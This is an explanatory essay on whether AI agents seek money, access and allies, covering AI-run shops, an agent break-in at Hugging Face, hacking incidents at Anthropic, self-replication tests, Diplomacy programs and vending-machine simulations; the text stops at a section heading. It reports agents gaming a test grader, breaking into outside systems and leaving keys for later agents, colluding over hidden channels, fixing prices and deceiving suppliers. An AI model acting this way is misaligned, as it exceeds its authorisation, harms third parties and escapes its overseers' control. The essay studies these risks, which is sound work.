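Andon Labs signed the lease for the Stockholm café, which opened in mid-April 2026. Mona, an agent running on Google's Gemini, manages the café, and people make the coffee. In mid-May, the trade outlet PYMNTS covered the first two weeks in *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) was less positive. By 12 May, the café had taken in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget.

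Mona handled institutions well. It arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff, obtained permits for outdoor seating, and opened accounts with wholesalers. It was much worse at routine buying. It ordered too much bread on some days and failed to order any on others, and it bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees. InternetUA's *Закупив помідори і яйця. Як ШІ керує шведською кав’ярнею* (2026) reports that Mona also ordered 120 eggs for the café, which has no stove or oven, and warned a barista about a 150-person event that didn't exist. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blames the model's limited memory, since Mona forgets what it has already ordered.

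Gloves and eggs can't explain much of a $16,000 bill, though, or why customers stopped coming. InternetUA reports that a large part of the money went on one-off set-up costs. In its first four weeks, the café took about $200 a day. By November it had fewer than ten purchases on most days, Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*. On many days, running the model cost at least as much as the café took. Ten purchases of $10 each would bring in $100, so sales have probably fallen by at least half. Perhaps the first customers were curious about the AI, and Mona didn't turn them into regulars.

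Artem Yatsenko, a Ukrainian restaurateur, offers another explanation in InternetUA's article. He thinks Mona's owners told it to run a café without giving it a proper framework, and that the AI itself isn't stupid. An experienced manager brings that framework from previous jobs. If Yatsenko is right, Mona's main weakness is a lack of knowledge, and a good briefing might fix a lot of it.

The San Francisco shop started with even more advantages. Andon Labs' founders signed a three-year lease in a good location and gave $100,000 to Luna, an agent that runs on Claude. After five months, $60,000 remained, and revenue was far below the cost of running the AI. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a reporter from the news site SFGate who visited on a sunny weekday afternoon and found no other customers. The stock included random paperbacks, Chinese checkers and soap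 dispensers.

Luna had five months to notice that its soap dispensers weren't selling. It also had a sales record, a location with plenty of passers-by, and staff who met its few customers, so a lack of time or legal standing can't explain its choice of stock. Luna either didn't learn from its sales or couldn't think of anything better. Memory was a problem here too. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but had forgotten the attendance policy it wrote.

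It is also unclear how much Luna was in charge. A clerk told *IEEE Spectrum* that it was almost like running the store himself, alongside "an AI that has a checklist", though he also called Luna a decent manager. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except to market Andon Labs. If the owners value publicity more than profit, they have little reason to step in when the shop is losing money, so its losses may continue longer than an ordinary business's would.

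### What would a person have earned?

Neither Andon Labs nor Bottleneck Labs reports a comparison with human founders working under the same limits, and nobody else appears to have run one. Without one, we can't tell how much of the losses came from the agents rather than the task.

The best-known accounts of human attempts come from the founders themselves. In *How I Made $1,000 in 24 Hours (Sumo Jerky Case Study)*, Kagan (2020) describes setting up a dried meat subscription in 2014 and reaching the target within a day. Kagan called and emailed offices and health-conscious professionals, and sold three months at a time instead of one. The account now promotes a book, and people whose attempts failed are less likely to write about them. Kagan was also an experienced entrepreneur who let his existing audience choose the product, though he didn't advertise to them.

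Kagan's approach would have broken the rules of the Andon Labs trial, which barred cold outreach. Bottleneck Labs' agents were allowed to write to strangers but made no sales from 2,797 emails, so permission was evidently not enough. Kagan could answer objections on the phone, whereas the agents mostly sent more email.

The 4% conversion rate gives a rough estimate of how a person would do under Andon Labs' rules. Someone who bought as many clicks as Fable and sold to 4% of the visitors would have lost about $14 per business, assuming the extra orders cost nothing to fulfil. Established sites probably raise that 4% average, so a newcomer might do worse. But a person could also do better by choosing a much better product or already knowing a customer. A small loss seems the most likely result for a competent founder in 77 hours, with a few making a good profit.

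### What the losses say about the three claims

These trials give little support to the correlation claim. Fable leads Make Me a Million-Bench by sales and Astra leads it by profit, so the order of the three models depends on the measure. The seven models in Bottleneck Labs' trial all tied at zero. GPT-6 Astra made $15,515 in Andon Labs' simulated vending business, but its successor sold nothing to real people. The successor's caution makes those two results hard to compare. Repeating the same trial with each new generation of models would be more informative.

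If agents earn money using the same mechanisms they use for other hard projects, they should show the same weaknesses in both. Some results suggest that they do. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. Luna, which was left with unsold stock, also resembles the research agents that kept going with an unpromising approach after reviewers had criticised it. On the other hand, GPT-5.6 Sol improved an app's code but couldn't find users for it. Selling may need separate mechanisms, or the same planner may have known a lot about code and very little about where customers are. A trial that gave half the agents a detailed briefing on their market would help to tell these explanations apart.

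Astra can prove new theorems but made no sales. This isn't yet a counterexample to the inseparability claim, because Astra declined some of the steps that selling required and had only three days to learn to sell.

That is too little time to learn much about customers. Fable's sites got about 650 clicks spread over five sites, but telling a 2% conversion rate from a 3% one takes about 3,800 visitors per version of a page. More time alone would not solve the problem, because Fable was losing money fast enough to use up its $5,000 in 16 days. By then it would have had about 3,200 clicks, still too few to test one version properly. To survive for a year, it would have to learn more from each customer, perhaps by asking why they bought, or find customers who cost less to reach.

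## Do AI agents go after computing power and access during technical work?

AI models have struggled to find paying customers, but they have been much better at getting into other people's computers. In July 2026, about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were trying to pass a test, and nobody had asked them to attack the company.

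The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity exercises. In each one, an agent must break into a practice program through a specified weakness and retrieve secret text, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI switched off its usual safeguards to see the most its models could do, and ran the test on computers that were supposed to have no internet access.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened during six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI models under control. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but the investigators used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models for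 free.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages on a shared board. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. By the next day, agents were inside Hugging Face's systems, and over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board quickly joined in. OpenAI reports that they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's live dataset servers and copied four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling a single server to having administrator powers over several groups of machines. Early on 12 July, the leading agents all stopped, probably because an outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

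### What the agents wanted

Many ExploitGym exercises appear to have no solution. An agent given one of these is in the same position as the planner with the 1,200-unit job, which could not finish by working alone and so had reason to try even an option that was unlikely to succeed. According to OpenAI, no model has ever solved 198 of the exercises. These make up 22% of the test but 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved exercise was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that a model had solved.

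Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any exercise without doing it. They could have submitted these flags and received full marks, because OpenAI didn't check the transcripts to see how flags were obtained. But the agents had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and concluded from it that a grader would read their transcripts and disqualify any flag obtained in the wrong way. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool this supposed grader, and broke into Hugging Face largely in the hope of learning how it worked. If they had known there was no such check, they would have been less interested in access, because they would have submitted their flags and stopped.

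Wijk and colleagues had an AI model label the reasons 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
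| Resetting the practice program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

For nearly all of these agents, access was a step towards passing the assigned test by cheating. The 66 agents interested in infrastructure or credentials are closer to the general pattern that Bostrom predicted, because a password is useful for many purposes. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often had no clear idea how Hugging Face would help them and hoped to find something worth sharing. The agent that first ran commands on the company's servers noted that it had a large budget left and "can help broader ecosystem", but by this it meant other agents taking the same test.

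These figures are rough. The investigators had no time to check the labels in detail, and they warn that the model doing the analysis often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about.

The agents generally knew that they had gone beyond their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." At least one refused to take part. Between three and six considered telling a human, but none did. Another agent found email credentials on a computer the group had broken into, and asked whether it should write to a dataset's owner to request access. A second agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), and the first obeyed. In this case, the agents had the means to try persuasion and decided against it, so the fact that they relied on hacking doesn't show that they were poor at persuasion.

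The agents had more trouble opening accounts than taking over servers. They tried to create their own Hugging Face accounts, but the site rejected some of them as bots, and OpenAI told the investigators that it had seen no successful attempt. Apparently unable to sign up, the agents relied on other people's credentials.

### How ordinary tasks taught the habit

A good programmer with no background in security probably couldn't have broken into Hugging Face, because breaking in required finding flaws that nobody had reported. But only a few agents had to find them. Those agents posted instructions that hundreds of others could follow with little more than ordinary engineering ability.

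About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, among other things. When OpenAI reviewed its training records, it found that it had also been rewarding models for gaining access they weren't supposed to have.

Some of these cases had nothing to do with security. In one, an agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site with a particular time on it. The site had no option for setting the time, so the agent explored its surroundings, took full control of the machine and changed the time. In another, an agent had to recreate a piece of software by studying its behavior, but it got access to the original and copied it. Both agents received the reward for a finished task. This kind of probing became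 more common during one of the research model's training runs.

The first sign of trouble also came from office work, on 8 May, when an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked documents that it couldn't open without the internet. It tried to break through to the internet and failed. Other agents, working on different training tasks, had succeeded by 26 May.

The spreadsheet and the social media post are better evidence about planners in general than the break-in at Hugging Face. Cybersecurity exercises consist of gaining access, so an agent that attacks the wrong computer is using the skill the exercise requires on the wrong target. Working on a spreadsheet doesn't require that skill. The agent went after access because it was missing something it needed, and nobody had set out to teach it how to gain access.

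This gives the inseparability claim some support, but only for access. A developer who wants an AI engineer that persists through difficulties will train it on huge numbers of tasks, and some of them will be faulty. If the score depends only on the finished work, training will reward agents that seize access to get around the faults. OpenAI says it tries to repair faulty tasks but can't ensure, at the scale of its training, that every problem has a proper solution. Better tasks or stricter scoring might still make it possible to train persistence without rewarding agents for seizing access, and nothing in these examples would teach a model to find customers or open a bank account.

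The agents' willingness to seize access was much easier to change than their ability. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises outside systems during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, running the model with the software and instructions from Codex, OpenAI's programming product, cut the rate to less than 1% of what it had been, though the model could presumably still compromise those systems. Agents were also more likely to join the message board the longer OpenAI let them reason.

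### Access that outlasted the agents

The agents' access outlasted their runs. OpenAI reports that on 19 July, agents based on another internal model from the same family as Astra found keys that earlier agents had left in a shared software store. They used the keys to regain administrator powers over the store, then took control of a group of OpenAI's research computers and may have exposed part of the group to the internet. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert that day, and the company stopped the evaluation.

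OpenAI linked the alert to a run of ExploitGym, so these agents may also have been trying to get a better score. Earlier that month, an agent had tried to make the test load an altered practice program that would be easier to break into. OpenAI found no sign that this worked.

No single agent had to plan far ahead to build up this access. Many ran for only a few days, but the agents of 19 July started with keys that other agents had collected. Limiting how long each agent runs therefore wouldn't prevent accumulation if agents can leave resources where later ones will find them.

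### Working backwards to money

Anthropic's models have also broken into real systems during tests, without help from other agents. In July, Anthropic reported three such incidents, which it found by reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs. It later found a fourth, and then searched about 481 million transcripts without finding any others as serious. In all four, the model's task was to retrieve a flag from a practice machine. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had left them connected.

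Anthropic published a fuller assessment of three of the incidents in September. Opus 4.7 realised that its target was a real company, but the company had the same name as the fictional target, and the model assumed the company was part of the exercise. It downloaded user data and deleted records. An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, decided that it was inside a full replica, and broke into several outside accounts. It stopped as soon as it realised its mistake. When Anthropic reran the model from earlier points in the same transcript, it usually continued, so stopping may have been luck.

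The Claude Mythos 5 case is the closest to the textbook picture of resource acquisition. The model tried to open an account on PyPI, the public store where programmers get most Python software. That required an email address, which required a phone number, which required money. The model tried to use credentials for payment services and looked for cryptocurrency, but neither worked. It then found a free email service and no longer needed the money. It opened the account and published harmful software, which 15 outside systems installed. This eventually gave the model access to a security company's database.

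Mythos 5 worked backwards from the account to the money, just as a delivery planner works backwards from York to a filling station. Money was only a means to the account, and the model stopped pursuing it once a free route appeared. Much of the plan needed no special skill in acquiring resources, since opening an account and publishing a package are everyday tasks for a programmer. The model failed to get even enough money for a phone number, but one attempt can't show whether it lacked the skill or there was no money within reach.

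Mythos 5's beliefs are harder to determine. It repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. But when Anthropic showed other copies of the model individual results from the run, without the earlier context, those copies were much more likely to recognise that the results came from real systems. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 admitted more often that it might do harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic concludes that the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified finishing its task, and that it was reckless about the consequences.

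In July, Anthropic largely accepted what its models wrote about their own beliefs, and it now considers doing so a mistake. The same caution applies to the reasons OpenAI's agents gave for attacking Hugging Face.

Anthropic found no sign that any of its models had goals beyond the assigned task. It also built a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident. In the simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Willingness to seize access can evidently fall from one generation of models to the next. However, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the test can't show what they would do if they knew it was real.

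This kind of behaviour can also occur without a faulty set-up. OpenAI reports that in tests by the AI Security Institute, a British government body, GPT-5.6 Sol registered accounts with outside services while looking for a way to reach its practice target. The institute had not told the agents how they could use the internet, and thinks this may have contributed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another of the institute's tests, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after the testers deliberately gave it internet access. Both models were again doing security work, and both managed to register accounts, which OpenAI's agents could not do at Hugging Face. This suggests that whether an agent can get an identity online depends a good deal on how strict the website is.

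### The agent that mined cryptocurrency

In every case so far, the agent sought access because it seemed useful for a task. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes a stranger case involving ROME, a model that an Alibaba-affiliated team trained to write software and operate computers. During training, the company's firewall reported suspicious traffic from the training servers. The team found that the agent had opened a connection to an outside machine and used some of the training hardware to mine cryptocurrency (earn digital coins by performing calculations).

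The team matched the times of the firewall alerts to the agent's actions, which makes an outside intruder a less likely explanation. They say that the instructions didn't mention mining or outside connections, and that the tasks didn't require them. They attribute the behaviour to training that rewards success at tasks while leaving the agent free to use its tools.

If the account is right, ROME is the clearest known case of an agent diverting computing power for something outside its assigned work. Mining would have required only ordinary engineering ability, since the software is free and easy to run. But the team has not published the transcripts or said where the coins would have gone. If the agent couldn't use the account receiving them, it gained nothing it could spend. It may have been imitating the many online descriptions of hackers who install mining software on other people's servers,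 or it may have run a program without knowing that it contained a miner. The agent's written reasoning just before the mining began would help distinguish these explanations from a plan to make money.

### Testing for the ability directly

Incidents show what agents chose to do in unusual circumstances. To measure ability, testers have to tell a model to acquire something.

*RepliBench* (2025), from the AI Security Institute, tests the abilities an AI would need to copy itself across the internet without human help. It divides the job into obtaining resources, getting hold of the model's own weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), installing copies on new computers, and keeping those copies running. Five leading models attempted its 86 tasks, which are grouped into 20 families, using simulated services where the real ones would have been risky or illegal.

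The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 task families, and in nine on the hardest version of each family's tasks. Models could rent computers from cloud providers and steal weights that had only simple protection. They struggled to pass the identity checks that banks and other companies run on new customers, and to set up copies that would keep running reliably.

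Counting one success in ten attempts as a pass makes a model look more reliable than it is. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds only 7% of the time has a 52% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. This measure is sensible for software attacks that an agent can repeat freely, but less so for a bank that blocks an applicant after the second false document. But ten attempts are very few compared with the number made at Hugging Face. If each of 700 agents had a 1 in 200 chance of finding a way in, there was a 97% chance that at least one would find it, and that agent could then tell the others.

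Claude 3.7 Sonnet is now an old model. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute reported that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025. Models had improved at simple versions of the early steps, including the identity checks that had held them back in RepliBench. The institute still thought they were unlikely to self-replicate in the real world, where they would have to complete many steps in a row undetected.

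This rise fits the correlation claim, since models improved at mathematics and programming over the same years. It is weaker evidence about the identity claim, because many RepliBench tasks are engineering problems that end with the model holding a resource, and a model that gets better at running servers will also get better at renting them. The tasks that involve passing identity checks are more informative, because they require knowledge of how institutions verify people, and models were weak at them in early 2025, when they were already good programmers. Models seem to have improved at these checks within a year, at least in simplified tests.

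Testers measure acquisition separately partly because a single score for general ability would hide which steps a model can't do. One AI might be able to copy itself but not pay for a server, while another might be able to pay but not keep its copies running. Knowing which step fails shows where a safeguard would help, such as stricter checks at cloud companies. Researchers can also study each step separately without letting a model attempt the whole sequence on the real internet.

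Direct tests can also give earlier warning than incident records. OpenAI's agents were able to break into Hugging Face before a faulty test gave them a reason to. Until then, a record with no incidents would have looked reassuring, but a direct test could have revealed the ability. OpenAI was running ExploitGym for that purpose when the agents got out.

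## Does winning allies take more than planning?

An agent needs someone's consent to gain an ally, but not to break into a server. The board game Diplomacy is the clearest test of whether good planning is enough to get that consent. Seven players each command one of Europe's great powers, starting with three or four of the map's 34 supply centres, and a player who holds 18 wins. Everyone writes orders in secret and reveals them at the same time. An attack on a defended place needs support from a second unit, which may belong to another player, so hardly anyone gets far without help from rivals.

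In the full game of Diplomacy, players negotiate between turns, and nothing forces them to keep their promises. In the "no-press" version, they can't talk, so they can signal only through their moves.

### Why practising against yourself isn't enough

Programs became superhuman at chess and Go by playing huge numbers of games against copies of themselves, a method called self-play. There is a mathematical reason this works in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. Given enough computing power, self-play settles on a strategy that won't lose on average against anyone in a balanced game, so the program doesn't need to know anything about its opponent.

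That guarantee disappears when players need each other. Suppose England and France want to capture a city together. One has to attack while the other supports, and it doesn't matter which does which. If both attack or both support, they fail. A program that practises with copies of itself will settle on one arrangement, say that England attacks. If human players have settled on the other, the program will fail whenever it works with them. Searching further ahead won't help, because the only problem with its choice is that its partners don't share it.

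In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested DORA, a program they built at Facebook (now Meta) that learned Diplomacy entirely from self-play. In a two-player version of the game, DORA took 78% of the points over 26 games against top human players, after a correction for luck. In the seven-player game, where equally good players average one seventh of the points (14.3%), a single DORA scored 11% among six copies of SearchBot, a program based on human games. A single SearchBot among six DORAs scored 1.1%.

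DORA could therefore play very well, but only with partners that shared its habits. Even a second DORA, trained in the same way from a different random start, didn't share them. A single DORA playing with six copies of the other scored 7.5% or 3.2%, depending on which was alone. This makes it less surprising that the agents in the Hugging Face break-in cooperated so readily, since nearly all were copies of one model.

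The researchers also tested programs with different mixtures of planning and human knowledge, all using the same type of neural network. Each program played alone against six copies of the original SearchBot.

| How the program chooses its moves | Score |
|---|---|
| Imitates human players without looking ahead | 2.1% |
| Learns from self-play alone (DORA) | 11.0% |
| Looks one turn ahead, using what it learned from human games | 13.9% |
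| Learns from self-play, but starts from human games and keeps drawing its candidate moves from human play | 36.3% |

In Diplomacy, neither imitation nor self-play alone reached the average player's score of 14.3%, but the program that combined them scored more than twice that. The same program scored only 3.2% against six copies of DORA, so skill at Diplomacy partly depends on who the other players are.

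### Planning around other people's habits

The next Meta program, Diplodocus, built a model of human behaviour into the planning itself. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, assume that each player tries to score well but pays a penalty for departing from human custom:

$$\tilde{u}=u-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\tau)$$

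Here π is a way of playing, u is its expected score, and τ is how humans usually play, learned from past games. D_KL measures how far π departs from τ, and λ sets how heavily to penalize that departure.

For example, suppose that humans defend a border 90% of the time and attack 10% of the time, although attacking would score 0.1 higher. If the other players' moves are fixed, the formula has a player with λ = 0.1 attack 23% of the time and a player with λ = 0.01 attack almost always. The higher λ is, the more closely the player follows human habit instead of choosing the move with the best score.

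Diplodocus models the other players as a mixture of both types. It plans its own moves with a very low λ, so it looks for the best response to players who act partly out of habit.

The researchers tested Diplodocus and DORA in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had one program and six humans, who knew that a program was playing but not which player it was. Two versions of Diplodocus had average scores of 27% and 26%, and ranked first and third among the 43 participants who played at least five games. DORA averaged 13% and ranked 32nd. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than the best humans. But the gap between the top Diplodocus version and DORA is nearly three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be luck.

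Three expert players also judged the programs' moves without knowing which program had made them. All three named a version of Diplodocus as the strongest and chose a version of it as the program they would most like to cooperate with. Diplodocus evidently became attractive as an ally without being able to send messages to other players.

Diplodocus did this without simply copying people. A program that can predict what people expect can also work out when an unexpected move would help it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes how Diplodocus often abandoned areas that humans consider vital and pushed into places that were easier to defend. In one game it moved into an Austrian home centre early, which players would often read as an act of war. One expert suspected that experienced players could improve their average results by adopting its approach, but hated the idea of risking a good game that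 way.

Cicero, also released in 2022, played the full game with negotiation. Meta AI (2022) describes it as a planner joined to a dialogue model. The planner used the board and the conversation so far to predict what the other players would do, then chose a plan. The dialogue model, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, wrote messages to fit that plan. It was trained first on internet text and then on more than 40,000 human games. Meta labelled the messages in those games with the moves the senders were planning, which taught the model to write messages that supported a given plan.

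Cicero played 40 games of Diplomacy in an anonymous online league, scored more than twice the human average, and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) presents it as the first AI to reach human level at the game.

Meta's engineers chose to build Cicero in two parts, so its design doesn't show that planning and persuasion have to be separate skills. DORA and Diplodocus are more informative because they use similar search but make different assumptions about other players. DORA had no model of human customs. That fits the identity claim, since much the same planning method could work with allies once it had the right information. It also shows that a superhuman planner can lack that information completely. Like AlphaGo, though, DORA does no research, so it can't refute the inseparability claim.

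### Do language models already know enough about people?

DORA was trained without any examples of human play, but language models are trained on vast numbers of negotiations, quarrels and betrayals, along with advice on how to handle them. That training may already supply much of what DORA lacked.

Some evidence points this way. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) describes software that lets ordinary language models play the full game without special training. Larger models did best, but smaller ones still played adequately. Training on the game also helps. *DipLLM* (2025) describes a language model trained for the no-press version that averaged 23% against a set of earlier programs, including Cicero without its usual search.

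These results are weak evidence of how language models perform with human partners. Seven language models may share conventions that people don't, much as seven copies of DORA did. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) notes that models and humans can negotiate quite differently, and that changing the prompt can turn a model from cooperative to adversarial without retraining. One game therefore shows only how a model negotiates under one set of instructions. Repeating the 2022 tournament with one language model and six people in each game would be a much better test.

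### Bargaining for colleagues' belongings

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested models on bargaining over people's real belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each had a $100 budget. AI agents then posted ads, haggled and closed deals on the employees' behalf, and nobody could intervene.

The company ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, every agent used Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Haiku 4.5, its smallest. The employees didn't know about the difference in models, or which market would count, until the end. The one that counted used only Opus and produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

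In the mixed markets, people with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. Anthropic also compared prices for the 161 items that sold in at least two markets. Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more and bought it for $2.45 less, roughly 13% and 12% of the average price of about $20. Opus sold one broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

Some of the differences are less reliable. Items that Opus offered were about seven percentage points more likely to sell, but that could be chance. Opus sellers averaged $24.18 with Haiku buyers and $18.63 with Opus buyers, a gap of $5.55. That is more than twice the $2.45 Anthropic found when it compared like with like, so much of the gap probably comes from differences in what was sold.

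Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect after Anthropic adjusted for the higher asking prices of people who gave that instruction. The model's ability apparently mattered more than the instruction. This supports the correlation claim, since Opus is better than Haiku at most things, but we can't tell from two models from one company whether bargaining and technical work rely on any of the same mechanisms.

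People with the weaker model didn't seem to notice. Participants rated Haiku's deals 4.06 on average and Opus's 4.05, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in another, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a difference that could easily be chance. An agent that gains at others' expense without their noticing has a good chance of keeping them as partners. But these people were colleagues trading small items, and no deal depended on an earlier one.

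### Truces between vending machines

Relationships last longer in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench Arena*, where several models run vending machines at the same location for a simulated year. Each tries to make more money than the others. They can email one another, trade goods and send money. They know their rivals are AIs, but human pseudonyms hide which model is which. In the July 2026 round, they could also report one another to a "management" that never did anything.

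A price-fixing agreement makes a rival a kind of ally, though it would be illegal between real companies. Futurism reports that Opus 4.6 formed a price-fixing cartel in an early round. In June, Fable 5 competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in five games, and Andon Labs found that only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such offers and GPT-5.5 never did, yet Fable 5 earned less than either. Fable 5 also planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer, "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain."

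In other simulations at Andon Labs, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents. The extra emails explain only part of its higher rate of collusion, because a larger share of Fable 5's emails were about coordinating.

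The models often betrayed each other in the July round. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals not to sell drinks for less than $2.15, when all of them were paying $1.50 a bottle. Once the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14, and Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus 5 matched the new price, Sol complained to management and demanded that it punish Opus 5.

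Breaking the agreement cost Sol one cent of a 65-cent profit on each bottle, so selling 2% more bottles would more than make up for it. Whether the gain lasts depends on how rivals respond. Suppose two sellers each sell 20 bottles a day at $2.15 and make $13. One cuts its price to $2.14, takes all 40 sales and makes $25.60, a gain of $12.60. If the other responds with a price war that drives both prices down to $1.60, each makes $2 a day, and by the second day of the war the first seller is worse off than if it had kept its price at $2.15. If the other only matches $2.14, the first seller keeps its one-day gain but loses the other's trust and makes 20 cents a day less than before.

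Opus 5 broke far more agreements than its rivals. According to TechFeed, it offered to end one price war while planning, in its private reasoning, to keep undercutting on its most profitable products. It also abandoned an agreement with Kimi K3, a Moonshot AI model, and didn't tell Kimi for a week.

The table gives average balances for the July games and for four games in September between newer models. The July figures come from TechFeed and the September ones from Andon Labs.

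| Round | Model | Final balance | Agreements with rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | about $7,400 | broke 2 |
| July | Opus 5 | about $7,000 | broke 11 |
| July | Kimi K3 | about $3,200 | broke 1 |
| September | GPT-6 Sol | $10,530 | did not collude |
| September | Opus 5.5 | $8,094 | did not collude |
| September | Grok 4.7 | $7,930 | did not collude |

Neither breaking agreements nor keeping them reliably made a model more money. Opus 5 broke 11 agreements over six games and finished slightly behind Sol, although it earned more than Sol when each ran a machine alone. Refusing refunds didn't win Opus 5 the round either. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that it paid customers $8.54 across all its games, while Sol paid $655 and won. Kimi broke only one agreement and came last, perhaps partly because Opus 5 had deceived it.

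Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times in September and rejected it each time. All three September models finished with more money than the July winner, without fixing prices. A model can evidently do well without colluding, but this doesn't show that collusion loses money, because the rivals in July were different.

All three newer models deceived their suppliers, and Andon Labs says GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model it had seen do so. Grok 4.7 also lied to rivals. GPT-6 Sol earned more than its predecessor when running a machine alone, and was less honest with suppliers. Opus 5.5 earned less than its predecessor and, unlike its predecessor, did not collude. How much a model earns and how it treats its partners therefore seem to be poor predictors of each other.

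### Alliances that last

A planner should keep an alliance only while it is useful, but language models sometimes keep one longer. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) gave pairs of agents a task where they checked each other's work. The agents couldn't satisfy the checking rule, and the reward favoured accepting the work anyway, so they learned to approve it unchecked. Many pairs continued after Cahyono told them the reward had stopped. When a new partner replaced one of the agents, the remaining agent still often accepted unchecked work, although the new partner never did.

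Erasing the agents' memories ended the collusion in every case. Repairing the fault that had made the rule impossible to satisfy also ended it. In this experiment, the agents seem to have kept colluding more out of habit, carried in memory, than because they had recalculated the advantage. Memory matters for honest alliances too, because an agent as forgetful as Luna, the San Francisco shop manager, could break a promise without meaning to.

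The largest gap in the evidence concerns reputation. In the real world, landlords, lenders and business partners ask for references and talk to one another. The human tournaments were anonymous, so nobody could refuse to work with Diplodocus or Cicero because of what it had done in an earlier game. The deals in Anthropic's market were over within a week. In the Arena, rivals could remember a broken truce, but only until the simulated year ended.

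A better test would have an agent work with the same people for several months under one name, and let half of them see its full record of kept and broken promises. If planning is enough to win allies, a strong planner should notice who can see the record and keep more of its promises to those people without anyone telling it to. It should also find ways to rebuild trust after a mistake. If it kept losing partners who could see its record, even though it knew why they left, it would lack something other than information.

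## Can a strong planner be confined to one field?

DORA was a poor ally for human players because its training left out human customs. Developers could deliberately limit a strong planner's training in a similar way to keep it from using its skill outside one field.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) say an AI agent could be limited by narrowing its knowledge to one field, reducing the range of its actions, or letting it plan only over a short horizon. They instead favour building a system that explains the world but has no goals in it.

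These proposals can be compared on the 30-day job, where the planner can finish its 1,200 units of computation only by spending six days obtaining two more machines. Suppose it could instead spend those six days rewriting its program to run three times as fast. Either way, it would produce nothing for six days and then 60 units a day, for a total of 1,440. A well-targeted restriction would block the planner from obtaining machines but still let it rewrite the program, which is the kind of engineering people want from a confined planner.

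### A short horizon

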